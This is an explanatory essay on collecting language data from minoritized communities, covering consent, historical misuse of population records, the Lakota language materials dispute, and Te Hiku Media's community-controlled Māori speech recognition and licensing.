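# Data collection for underrepresented groups in language technology: consent, community collaboration and the risks of being counted

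## Why some groups have little data, and what can follow from being counted

Language technology is software that recognises, translates or produces human language, including dictation programs, machine translators, voice assistants and the large language models behind chatbots. Nearly all of these systems learn from examples, which may be recordings with transcripts, sentences paired with translations, or very large quantities of ordinary text. They tend to work well when they have plenty of examples of a group's language, and make more mistakes when they have too few to learn it properly. Researchers call this shortage data sparsity.

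The groups with little data are mostly minoritized, meaning that they hold less power in a society, whatever their size. They include speakers of languages that governments once tried to eliminate, speakers of stigmatized dialects, disabled people and queer people. Collecting more data from these groups would reduce the shortage, but a collection of a group's speech also records who belongs to the group and how its members talk. People who had no part in making the collection may copy, sell or search it. So it matters who wanted the data, who agreed to its collection and who controls it afterwards.

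### Where the gaps come from

English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people. It makes up about 45% of internet content and made up 93% of the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, according to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024). Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages appear rarely or not at all in such training data. Part of the reason is colonial history. Where courts, schools and ministries work in English or French, few official documents or textbooks exist in the languages that most people speak at home. Some languages have several competing spellings, and some have no written form. Men, city dwellers and people with more money and schooling are also more likely to have internet access, so text on the web over-represents them.

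The usual term for a language with little digital text or speech is "low-resource", though some communities prefer "under-resourced". Liu, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Not always about you*, object that the label is too broad, since it covers both Finnish, which millions of people use for everything, and Seneca, an Indigenous language of North America with a handful of fluent speakers. In the abstracts of the main computational linguistics archive, they found 163 languages that researchers had described in such terms. Ninety-nine were widely spoken and well supported, and only 25 had few speakers and little support. The distinction matters for planning data collection because money and a year of work can fill a gap in a language with ten million speakers, but a few elders cannot record hundreds of hours of speech, whatever the budget.

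Data can also be scarce for some varieties of widely spoken languages. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, did poorly on AAE after being trained on white mainstream English. The existing labelling rules also did not cover constructions common in AAE, a gap that more text alone would not have fixed, so the experimenters had to write new rules.

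### From scarcity to error

Training adjusts a model to lower its average error over all the examples. If a group supplies one example in a hundred, mistakes on that group barely affect the average, so learning the group's sounds or grammar would lower it very little. Overall test scores hide the problem in the same way. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for most speakers and 40% wrong for a group that supplies 1% of the words in the test. The overall figure is 5.35%, and a buyer who sees only that number will think the product is good.

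The standard measure for automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the person spoke. Suppose someone says "she left the keys on the table" and the software writes "she left keys on the cable today". It has dropped one "the", replaced "table" with "cable" and added "today". That makes three errors in seven words, a rate of about 43%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. The formula also gives every word equal weight, so leaving out "not" raises the rate by the same amount as leaving out "the", even in a medical note.

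Researchers who work on underrepresented languages report scarcity of data as their most common problem. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 of them, and 78% named it as a limitation. But 58% also complained that the data they did have was unrepresentative, for instance because it consisted of stilted translations. More data of that kind would teach a model a version of the language that nobody speaks.

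### The case for collecting more

The plainest argument for collecting data about a group is that it can lead to better tools. A second is that a company must know which of its users belong to a group to work out that group's error rate. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) set out this second argument in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* before they criticise it. They wrote the paper at the Partnership on AI, a research organisation partly funded by companies. They note that systems that ignore race or gender have often turned out as discriminatory as what came before them. Without group data, companies tend to release a system, learn of its failures from angry individuals and then patch it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many American state and local authorities left race out of their case records, so the particular danger to Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities stayed largely hidden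 until the records improved.

Being counted can also bring recognition. Health and education researchers in the United States have tried to separate the many populations that official forms group together as "Asian American and Pacific Islander", because the broad label hides the worse-off groups within it. For languages, the speakers themselves often want the recognition. In a survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues, respondents who wanted to build language technology more often wanted it for their own language than for as many languages as possible. The researchers interpret this to mean that some people feel they owe it to their language.

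### What a register can become

The best-known historical reason to fear being counted comes from the Netherlands. Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since the nineteenth century for ordinary administration, such as taxes, elections and military service. Each entry included the resident's religion. Shortly before the Second World War, the government moved the registers to a personal card for each resident, which followed people when they changed towns. Germany occupied the country in May 1940 and in January 1941 ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. The existing cards made it hard to stay off the list or to move unnoticed. Officials in Amsterdam drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The occupiers and the police who worked with them used the lists to find people for deportation. Of about 140,000 Jews in the country, some 102,000 died,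 a far higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians disagree about how much of the difference the registers explain, since the form of the occupation and the lack of escape routes also mattered. The Dutch resistance thought the cards dangerous enough to attack the Amsterdam registry in March 1943 and set fire to it.

In the United States, the records came from the 1940 census. The Constitution requires a census every ten years to divide seats in Congress among the states, and the 1940 form included a question about race, with "Japanese" among the answers. Individual answers were confidential by law. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau made tables showing where Japanese Americans lived, in some cities block by block. The army used them to plan the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast to camps. The tables did not name anyone, but in 1942 Congress suspended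 the confidentiality rule for the duration of the war. In 2007, the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson showed that the Bureau had then handed over names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

Two features of these cases also apply to language data. First, counts without names were enough to plan a round-up, so removing names from a dataset protects a group less than it protects a person. Second, both sets of records were lawful and useful when officials made them. They became dangerous when the government changed in one country and the law changed in the other, and no participant could have taken those changes into account when answering the questions.

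Reuse in peacetime is usually less dramatic. In 2019 the US government built a tool that estimated prisoners' risk of reoffending, in order to choose rehabilitation programmes for them. Andrus and Villeneuve recount that in March 2020 the prison service received orders to use it to decide who could go home during the pandemic, although its data had never been meant for that purpose. Even data collection meant to improve fairness can go wrong. After studies found that face recognition worked worse on darker skin, IBM researchers assembled "Diversity in Faces", a million photographs annotated with skin colour, facial measurements and predicted age and gender. The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users had not explicitly agreed to this use. Field and colleagues report that some users sued, partly over increased surveillance, and warn that language researchers could easily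 repeat the mistake with social media posts.

Recordings of speech add a difficulty that a card index did not have, because deleting the name from a recording does not make it anonymous. The size and shape of a person's throat, mouth and nasal passages leave a pattern in the sound, and so do habits of rhythm and pronunciation. Speaker-recognition software reduces a few seconds of speech to a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers from another recording, which is how some banks check their callers. Anyone who has a second recording with a name on it, perhaps from a radio programme or a voicemail, can look for a match, and the speaker cannot change a voice like a password. In the smallest communities, people can recognise a speaker without software. Karuk, an Indigenous language of northern California, has about 25 speakers, who would presumably know one another's voices at once.

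### Conditions for acceptable collection

Andrus and Villeneuve write about labels such as race, gender and sexuality, but their argument also applies to speech recordings. A speech collection meant to represent one group labels everyone in it as a member of that group.

Data on group membership collected to expose discrimination can be used to discriminate against the people it describes. Authorities can also infer sensitive facts that were never recorded, such as a person's immigration status, from their country of birth, contact lists or language. People who know about these risks share less. After users of the gay dating app Grindr learned that it had passed their HIV status to analytics firms, far fewer of them continued to share it.

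The categories used to collect data can also leave groups out. Forms may offer no option for non-binary people, and a common American method of guessing race from surname and postcode can return only the six groups in its census data. Field and colleagues found that the US census was the most common stated source of racial categories among 79 language research papers that dealt with race, often with no reason given. Whoever holds the data also decides what counts as unfair treatment. Andrus and Villeneuve worry that a company could adjust its system until it passes a test the company designed, while the people concerned notice no improvement.

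They would allow the collection of such data, but only under demanding conditions. People must agree to a clear, specific and limited use and know who will have access. A banner with an "accept all" button does not achieve this. The holder must keep the data secure, tell participants whether it helped to find or reduce discrimination, and ask whether they still want to take part. Participants should be able to change how the data describes them. The group should also have a say in what the collectors measure and what counts as fair, preferably through a cooperative whose members pool their data or a trust with an independent trustee. Either would be a data steward, a body that holds data for others and decides who may use it and for what.

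Encryption and anonymisation meet only some of these conditions. They can hide one person's answers, but they give the group no say over the categories or the purpose. Poor people may join a trust mainly for the money, and a trust cannot by itself protect those who never joined. Andrus and Villeneuve concede that nothing obliges companies to deal with a trust. They add a condition that no form of governance can satisfy, which is that the system must not do harm simply by being in use. If it does, gathering data to make it less biased will probably make matters worse, because attention shifts from the system to its bias.

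### When one person's agreement is not enough

Research ethics and privacy law rest largely on individual consent, one person's informed agreement to a stated use of their data. This works reasonably well for a blood test but less well for language, because speakers share a language and a model learns about all of them from a few. The researchers Solon Barocas and Karen Levy use the term "privacy dependencies" for such cases, in which one person's privacy depends on what similar people disclose. If fifty speakers of a dialect donate recordings, software can be trained to recognize the dialect in the voice of someone who refused. Collective consent, in which a community agrees through its own institutions to a use of what its members share, is meant to address this problem.

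A dispute over Lakota, a language of the northern Great Plains, shows the gap between the two kinds of consent. Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, neither of whom is Native American, founded the Lakota Language Consortium, which produces dictionaries, a phone keyboard, flashcards and children's books. From 2005 Ullrich worked with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent elder of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, who supported the programme. Schafer (2024) reports in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* that the dispute began after her death. In August 2020 her grandson Ray Taken Alive, who teaches Lakota at a high school, asked for the recordings of her voice. He says Ullrich told him he could not share them without a grant. Ray Taken Alive then began posting lessons on Facebook based on what his grandmother had taught him, and received a notice of copyright infringement. Copyright can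 cover dictionaries and textbooks, though not a language itself, and the consortium was the sole owner of materials that Standing Rock elders had helped to make. The tribe banned the consortium and its founders from its land in May 2022. In October 2024 the tribal council resolved to sue for the recordings of its citizens and everything derived from them.

The consortium did not answer Schafer's requests for comment, but in a 2023 complaint to the South Dakota education authorities it accused Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, of a malicious campaign to defame it. The authorities ruled for the couple, who kept their teaching licences. On its website, the consortium promises to move the language data into community archives and says that the tribes will own it. By 2024 Ullrich was the only non-Native member of its board. Schools use its materials, including three on the Pine Ridge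 Reservation, home of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, which has supported the consortium in the past. But *Speaking Authorship*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that the consortium spent millions in federal grants that could have gone to Indigenous-led organisations.

Nobody disputes that Delores Taken Alive was willing to work with Ullrich, but her willingness could not settle whether her family would get copies, who would own a dictionary made partly from her words, or on what terms her tribe could teach from it. Collective consent is also difficult here because the language belongs to several nations, which disagreed. Nine tribes wrote letters in support of the Taken Alives, and the Oglala did not.

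In the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*, a Lakota critic whose grandmother was one of the consortium's main sources asks which tribal bodies ever gave the consortium permission. The critic writes that questions about copyright led to the idea of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, including their languages. Advocates derive this claim from the right of tribes to govern their own people and land. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, put the idea into practical form with the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics). Under these principles, data should benefit the people it came from, and they should decide how it is used. Anyone who works with the data must be able to account for how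 the work serves those people, whose rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse. The network wrote CARE to complement FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable), an earlier set of rules for scientific data that deals with how easily others can use data but not with who had the right to release it. Open and stewardship licences differ in the same way. An open licence lets anyone reuse data, usually including companies, while a stewardship licence allows only the uses that a community or its steward accepts.

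Some of this thinking has reached the companies that want the data. *Socially Responsible Data* has fifteen authors, seven of whom worked at Google Research, and the first of its twelve recommendations is to let communities decide whether they need a large language model in their language at all. Smart and colleagues suggest that some communities may have more use for affordable internet access or for fonts that display their script. They recommend that researchers respect a refusal. If a community agrees, researchers should treat its members as partners, support existing projects, find out who holds power locally, and pass on the technology as well as take the data. They should also settle who owns the data and who makes decisions, and Smart and colleagues warn that open-source data is not the same as community-owned data. These rules are sensible, but they bind nobody, including Google,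 and they leave open who should answer on behalf of a divided community, as the Lakota nations were.

Companies have their own reasons to want a dataset that looks diverse. In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) relay a warning about "diversity-washing", in which efforts to make data more representative bypass the consent of the people represented. Contributors' work can also go unacknowledged. In the survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues, more than two thirds of respondents said they had at least once not received proper credit, such as payment or authorship, for their work on a language project.

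Liu and colleagues, one of whom is Karuk, use a thought experiment about three invented communities to work through a company's offer. Elephant has about ten million native speakers, government support and 60 hours of recordings, and its speech recogniser reaches a word error rate below 20%. Ocelot has half a million speakers, a professor whom the community trusts and about 100 hours of recordings, and its recogniser does about as well. Coyote has a handful of fluent elders. A professor once recorded dozens of hours with them, then stopped returning the recordings. Starting again by itself, the community takes five years to record and transcribe 16 hours, of which only six are purely in its language, and its recogniser's error rate is just under 40%. That would be far too high for dictation, but the recogniser may still be good enough to produce rough transcripts for learners to correct,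 which is quicker than transcribing every recording from scratch.

The company, which makes a language-learning app, approaches all three before any of them has trained a recogniser and before Coyote has begun to make its own recordings. It wants Elephant and Ocelot to make their data public or hand it over as the company's property, and it offers Coyote learning apps in exchange for ownership of its data. Elephant accepts, Ocelot asks for time to think, and Coyote refuses, remembering the professor and a government campaign to wipe out its language a few generations earlier. Signing would be a much greater loss for Coyote, which would give up most of the data it will ever have, than for Elephant, which can record another 60 hours whenever it likes.

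The communities are invented, but people do disagree about whether such tools are worth having. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 23 language teachers from four endangered-language communities in North America. Only 17% said that speech recognition could not be useful to them, but some objected strongly, and one called it a way for linguists to fund themselves with money that speech communities needed. Liu and colleagues recommend that fluent elders who teach the language have at least a shared right to use all the data, and that their descendants inherit this right. The elders and the tribal archives should receive copies, once the elders have had the chance to remove gossip or culturally sensitive material. No recogniser should depend on outsiders owning the recordings. Under these rules, Ray Taken Alive could have had his grandmother's recordings without waiting for a grant.

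## Māori speech: a radio station that kept control of its recordings

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, had an advantage over the Taken Alive family because it already held the recordings of its elders. Five iwi (tribes) from the area own the station: Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Since 2018 it has used its archive and recordings donated by the public to build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It has refused to give the archive or the donated recordings to the large companies that want Māori speech.

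### An archive that began as radio

In 1867 the colonial government required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some teachers beat pupils who spoke Māori. As families later moved to the cities, the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). The government made te reo Māori an official language in 1987 and began funding tribal radio stations in 1990. About 71,000 people now speak the language well.

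Te Hiku went on air in December 1990. One programme, whose name means "the Māori language hour", consisted of interviews with elders who had grown up speaking the language. The topics varied, since the main purpose was to let listeners hear how people in the region talked. Staff also taped community meetings and the opening of ancestral houses. The archive includes the voice of Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century. Her grandson, Peter-Lucas Jones, now runs the station. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* puts the recordings of native speakers at about 1,000 hours.

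The elders who spoke on the radio in the 1990s could not have agreed to speech recognition, because nobody at the station was planning it then. The station relies on collective consent instead. On 30 May 2013, elders and other native speakers met on the tribal meeting ground of Ngāi Takoto and passed two resolutions that moved the station towards digital technology in order to spread the language of the Far North. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku's account, treats this meeting as the station's mandate. The local tribes also allowed Jones to digitise the archive. Although the living still have to consent on behalf of the dead, this is a firmer basis than the Lakota Language Consortium had, because the people who decide are mostly relatives of the people on the tapes and answer to the tribes' trustees.

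Jones and Keoni Mahelona, a Hawaiian engineer who became the station's chief technology officer, then needed somewhere to store the recordings. About 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the region, so the archive had to be online to reach them. YouTube and Facebook would have been free, but their terms gave the companies broad rights over whatever users uploaded. Te Hiku built its own platform instead. About twenty Māori stations now use it, and each controls its own material. Tahu Kukutai, a cofounder of the Māori data sovereignty network, traces this caution to the colonial censuses, in which the British counted the tribes to see how well assimilation was working.

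### Ten days of donated speech

In 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties and show a transcript beside each interview, so that learners could look up unfamiliar expressions. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe these speakers, and the work was slow. A speech recogniser would have helped, but training one required a large number of transcripts, which the station did not have.

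Many learners who could not transcribe an elder's speech could read a sentence aloud, so Te Hiku prepared sentences that covered the full range of sounds in the language and asked people to record themselves reading them. Each recording then came with its transcript. The station had money from a government fund for the project, and in 2018 it offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. Its staff contacted every Māori community group they could find, including canoe-racing teams and dance troupes. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. One contributor, the educator Te Mihinga Komene, read 4,000 phrases.

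Komene remembers the station promising that it would look after the recordings as *kaitiaki*, or guardians, "but you still own your audio". The prize no doubt helped, but a data scientist who later joined the project thought only a Māori organisation could have collected so much. The promise is easiest to keep for the recordings, which the station can store, return or delete. It is harder to keep for a model trained on them, because training combines 2,500 voices into one set of numbers, and removing one contributor would mean training the model again.

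Recordings of sentences read aloud are also a limited kind of data. People pause, mumble and interrupt each other when they talk, and the old speakers in the archive sound different from learners reading from a screen. Te Hiku's staff therefore went on to transcribe the archive. One person wrote each transcript and a senior language expert reviewed it, following written rules on spelling, numbers and where to divide the speech. The training data grew from about 400 hours for the first recogniser to 5,000 for the 2024 version.

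### Language experts with a veto

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station tried to fix one fault in this recogniser. In interviews, it often stopped transcribing when a second person began to speak and resumed only when the first speaker returned. To test for the problem, the language specialists put together an hour of local radio news, in which a presenter alternates with interview clips. The engineers then joined recordings of different people end to end so that the training data would contain more changes of speaker.

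The new version had a lower word error rate, and a company might well have released it. But when the language specialists read the transcripts, they found that it no longer transcribed a feature of local speech reliably. Most Māori speakers pronounce "wh" roughly as "f", while many in the Far North say "h". A Far North speaker says *hakarongo* (to listen), but everyone spells it *whakarongo*, and earlier versions had spelled it correctly from either pronunciation. The new one sometimes dropped the "w" and split the word, turning *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which means something like "dance front".

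The model had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two short words that can open a sentence. The specialists accepted this error for the time being because the sentence was grammatical with either word. But they would not release a recogniser that garbled the speech of the tribes that own the station, however good its average score was.

The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English it had recently added to help the model follow people who switch between Māori and English. In English, an "h" sound nearly always goes with the letter "h", so the extra hours may have weakened the link between that sound and "wh". To restore the balance, the engineers added about 90 hours of donated recordings with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificially assembled speech that switches between the two languages. The fault disappeared and the error rate fell further, but because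 they made both additions at once, they couldn't easily tell how much each contributed. The episode shows why it matters who can stop a release, since the Far North "h" is such a small part of all Māori speech that the average error rate hid the damage.

### How accurate it is, and on whose test

The Pulitzer Center reported in April 2022 that Te Hiku's first speech recogniser, built on free software from Mozilla, had reached 86% accuracy. In 2024 Leoni and colleagues reported that the word error rate had fallen from 27% to 10%. If accuracy means the share of words recognised correctly, the first model's error rate would have been about 14%, so the 27% figure presumably comes from a harder test.

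The station designed that test itself. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain how they chose the 37 speakers, 23 of them male. The recordings contain about 89,000 words of interviews, meetings and everyday talk. One part contains only native speakers born before 1930, because the station most wants learners to hear the elders' pronunciation. Other parts cover younger Māori speakers, New Zealand English and conversation that mixes the two languages. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test over-represents the Far North.

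Te Hiku made its own test because it thought the public alternative, FLEURS, was poor. FLEURS is a speech test covering about a hundred languages. Translators put sentences from English Wikipedia into each language, and volunteers or paid readers read them aloud. The Māori part has four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language badly, and at least one reader did not say what was on the page. The translator rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" with a word that describes physical weight or a heavy heart. As Te Hiku's recogniser got better on the old native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. They may be right, but a model can also get worse at other things as it becomes more specialised. The recogniser also got slightly worse on younger speakers and mixed conversation, which the station accepted.

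Te Hiku also runs its test on Whisper, a speech recogniser from the American company OpenAI. Whisper's large version has 1,550 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Te Hiku's model has 120 million. The station does not release the test, to protect the community's control of it. A company could also train on a published test and then score well on it. But without the test, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. In September 2024 Jones put the accuracy for Māori at 92% and called the tools better than those of the big companies. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) published the statement without naming a test. An article in IEEE Spectrum, *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), repeats the 92% and adds 82% for bilingual speech.

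These figures probably do not hold equally well for every tribe. In March 2024, the University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* described a plan to try the transcription tool on recordings from the university's sound archive, including other dialects, poor-quality tapes, songs and traditional chants, and to compare the output with human transcripts. The results would be a better guide for a family in another region than an average weighted towards Kaitaia.

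### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku has written a stewardship licence called *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), with separate versions for its different tools. At the start of each version, the station explains why it does not give everything away. It argues that most Māori lack the money and equipment to profit from free data, so an open licence would mainly help people who already have both.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other people's software send audio to the station's models and get text back. Papa Reo is the project behind the service. The station remains guardian of the service, while whoever sends in a recording remains guardian of that recording and may choose to let Te Hiku use it to improve the models. Under similar terms, an organisation that uploads audio to Kaituhi, a transcription website, stays in charge of it and decides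 which of its members can see it.

Rongo, an app that gives learners feedback on their pronunciation, processes speech on the phone, and nothing leaves the phone unless the user chooses to share it. If the user shares a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recording, the app's scores for it and the record of the user's progress. The station may use this material to improve its speech tools and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, provided that the purpose fits Māori custom and helps the language.

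*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the prohibited uses. Users may not use the service for surveillance or tracking. Speech recognition makes both much easier because it turns hours of recorded calls into searchable text, and Te Hiku Media warned in 2022 slides that governments were already using machine learning for surveillance and persecution. Users also may not mine Māori data or build Māori corpora (large collections of text or speech). Without this ban, a company could run thousands of hours of audio through Te Hiku's recogniser and train a competing model on the transcripts. A final clause prohibits anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty.

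The licence requires that any benefit from the data return to the people it came from, which makes part of CARE a condition of use. Some African licences have similar aims.

Kukutai reports that anyone who wants access to the service must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the prohibited purposes. If a customer breaks the agreement, Te Hiku can presumably withdraw access and sue for breach of contract, but only if it finds out. A company that trains a model on Te Hiku's transcripts need not publish them, and the model may show no obvious sign of where its training data came from. A court would also have to decide what it means for a use to fit *tikanga*, Māori custom. Harper-Hinton and Gardner (2025), in *Tikanga in Developing the Common Law of Contract*, write that New Zealand lawyers have discussed tikanga only a little in contract law, although judges have recently engaged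 with it in other cases.

In 2022 only Te Hiku had used the data licence, and the Pulitzer Center reported doubts about whether anyone could enforce it. The binding agreement that Kukutai describes partly answers these doubts for the service. But contributors still have to rely heavily on the station as well as the licence's wording, because Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress that will "evolve as we see fit".

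### Lionbridge and the station's own interest

Around the time of the 2018 campaign, Lionbridge, an American company that sells translation and language data, offered to pay for recordings of people speaking Māori. Te Hiku refused and, in a video, accused the company of digital colonisation. Jones later made a similar complaint about Duolingo, the language-learning company. He thought it would sell te reo back to the descendants of people whom schools had punished for speaking it. Mahelona compared this to "taking our land and selling it back to us".

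Te Hiku could refuse to sell its archive, but Lionbridge could still approach individual fluent speakers, who were free to accept the money. People object to selling partly because of what the buyer may do later. At the end of 2020, Lionbridge sold its AI data business to Telus International, a Canadian company. Speakers who had sold recordings to Lionbridge outright would have had little say in what happened to those recordings.

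The most pointed criticism of the refusal came from Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology and ethics. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru notes that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest in speaking out, because it was competing with a larger and richer company for the same work. Taiuru had defined digital colonisation by ten criteria in 2015, and thought only one could apply here. It concerns people who digitise Indigenous material without explaining the risks, including the loss of intellectual property, and Taiuru thought it could apply to Te Hiku as well as to Lionbridge.

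Taiuru also argues that no person or tribe owns te reo, and nor do Māori as a whole, so one organisation cannot claim that another is taking it away. The reasons given are that te reo is an official language, that the 2018 budget set aside almost $99 million for broadcasting and language bodies that promote it, and that people had campaigned for years to have everyone use it. In this account, both Te Hiku and Lionbridge could help the language spread, and automation would probably hurt interpreters and native speakers whoever develops it.

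In the same essay, Taiuru is more pessimistic about recording than Te Hiku is. Taiuru retells a story in which the hero Māui traps his aunt's voice in a gourd and uses it to summon her wind. She asks for the voice back, but he refuses. Taiuru writes that once someone has recorded a voice, the speaker can never get it back or control who hears it.

Te Hiku's interest in the matter does not make its objection wrong. The station belongs to five tribes, so its duty differs from that of a company owned by investors, and its contributors knew whom they were trusting. But Taiuru's point is relevant to the licence, which restricts other tribes as well as foreign companies. Te Hiku Media states that any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with its tool Kaituhi violates the licence. A tribe that wanted to train its own speech recogniser on transcripts made with Kaituhi would therefore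 need the station's permission, even if the recordings were the tribe's own. Te Hiku may be willing to give that permission, and it has shared its tools with smaller Polynesian projects. A researcher in the Cook Islands used its Māori data as a base and reached about 70% accuracy with tens of hours of local speech.

### Whisper and speech from the web

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 for anyone to download. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that the company had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which OpenAI's paper lists 1,381 hours as Māori. OpenAI had not asked the tribes for permission to use the Māori audio, which was more than four times the amount that 2,500 volunteers gave Te Hiku in its ten-day campaign.

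Four members of the Papa Reo project replied in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), objecting to the open release as well as the collection. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask where OpenAI and the makers of FLEURS got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something new from it and release that to everyone.

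OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings. Broadcasters, schools and public events are plausible sources, since much of the Māori speech on the web comes from them, often on YouTube, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. How much of the audio was Māori is also uncertain, because OpenAI's researchers used software to guess the language spoken in each recording. They compared the guess with the language of the captions. When the captions were in English and the speech seemed to be in another language, they kept the pair as an example of translation. The 1,381 hours of Māori consist of such pairs.

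The method went badly wrong for Welsh. Whisper translated Welsh poorly despite having some 9,000 hours of audio labelled as Welsh, and the researchers found that most of it was mislabelled English. The same may have happened with Māori. New Zealanders often use Māori greetings, names and phrases when they speak English, and the software could easily label a programme of that kind as Māori even if its captions were in English. The true amount of Māori may therefore be far below 1,381 hours. That would mean less Māori speech was taken, but it would strengthen another of Te Hiku's complaints, that companies build tools for a language without anyone on hand who can tell good Māori from bad. Jones made this point to Scoop in 2024 about both OpenAI and Google.

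The Kaitiakitanga licence can do little about any of this. A licence binds people who agree to it, and a company that copies audio from a public website has not agreed to it. A recording's copyright owner might sue, but that is often a broadcaster rather than the speaker, and lawyers dispute whether training a model on a recording infringes copyright. The tribe whose dialect is on the recording has even less legal recourse. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She suggests that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse. Te Hiku's most effective protection is keeping its recordings and models on its own equipment, though a determined listener can still copy anything it streams to the public.

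Removing the data afterwards is harder still. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that OpenAI consult Māori about their data and retrain Whisper without the language. Someone replied that the request was attached to an English-only version and pointed to the multilingual one. Even if OpenAI had agreed, copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

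Taiuru, who had doubted Te Hiku's case against Lionbridge, was among those alarmed by Whisper. "Data is like our land and natural resources," Taiuru said in the New Straits Times' *AI sparks concern about data sovereignty indigenous peoples* (2023). The two positions are compatible because Lionbridge offered to pay people who could say no, whereas OpenAI gave them no chance to refuse.

### Who may speak for the language

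Several bodies could claim the right to make decisions about te reo. Te Hiku answers to five tribes in one region. Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, is a public agency for the whole country and has been more willing than Te Hiku to work with large companies. In 2017 it ran a campaign with Google and Vodafone in which the public identified more than 67,000 places whose names people mispronounced. Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022) reports that Google then told its partners that its voice software could not recognise te reo, so the promised pronunciation tool never appeared. The commission later became guardian of the list of Māori words used in a project to create a New Zealand voice for Google's maps. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* describes a plan to pass the data to a wider group of custodians.

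An agreement over the archive of Radio New Zealand (RNZ), the public broadcaster, shows one way to share decisions about recordings. RNZ signed a preliminary agreement with Te Hiku in December 2023. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive that stores the old recordings, then discussed the proposal with tribes and individuals, both in an online meeting and directly. In September 2024 the three organisations announced four conditions. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings. Te Hiku receives only material that RNZ has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions. It may not rebroadcast the recordings or use them beyond what the parties agreed. The parties will also review whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and transcribing accurately, especially names no longer in use.

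RNZ had shared its archive with other broadcasters before, but never for building AI tools. The first batch came from a collection that was already open to the public. The conditions bind Te Hiku much as its own licence binds others, and the review gives tribes outside the Far North some evidence of whether their speech has benefited. The ban on profit clearly stops Te Hiku from selling the recordings, but if a business one day pays to use a recogniser trained partly on them, the parties will have to decide whether that counts as profiting from the recordings.

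### A voice from under eight hours

In 2026 a project at the University of Waikato, separate from Te Hiku, applied the idea of tribal control to a synthetic voice. Te Taka Keegan, a professor there, and his master's student Kingsley Eng wanted software that would read text aloud in the dialect of Waikato and Maniapoto, south of Auckland. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher from the region, agreed to record her voice for it. Katipa read 4.5 hours of text from books, then a list of sentences and rare words compiled by Keegan's brother, a linguist. Eng had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech after the recordings were cleaned, though developers often recommend hundreds of hours.

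Eng made up for the shortage by adapting a free set of rules that converts written Māori into sounds, so that the model did not have to learn pronunciation rules from the recordings. Vowel length can change the meaning of a Māori word, as in *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit). He tried three free speech programs and chose Piper, which runs on an ordinary computer without an internet connection.

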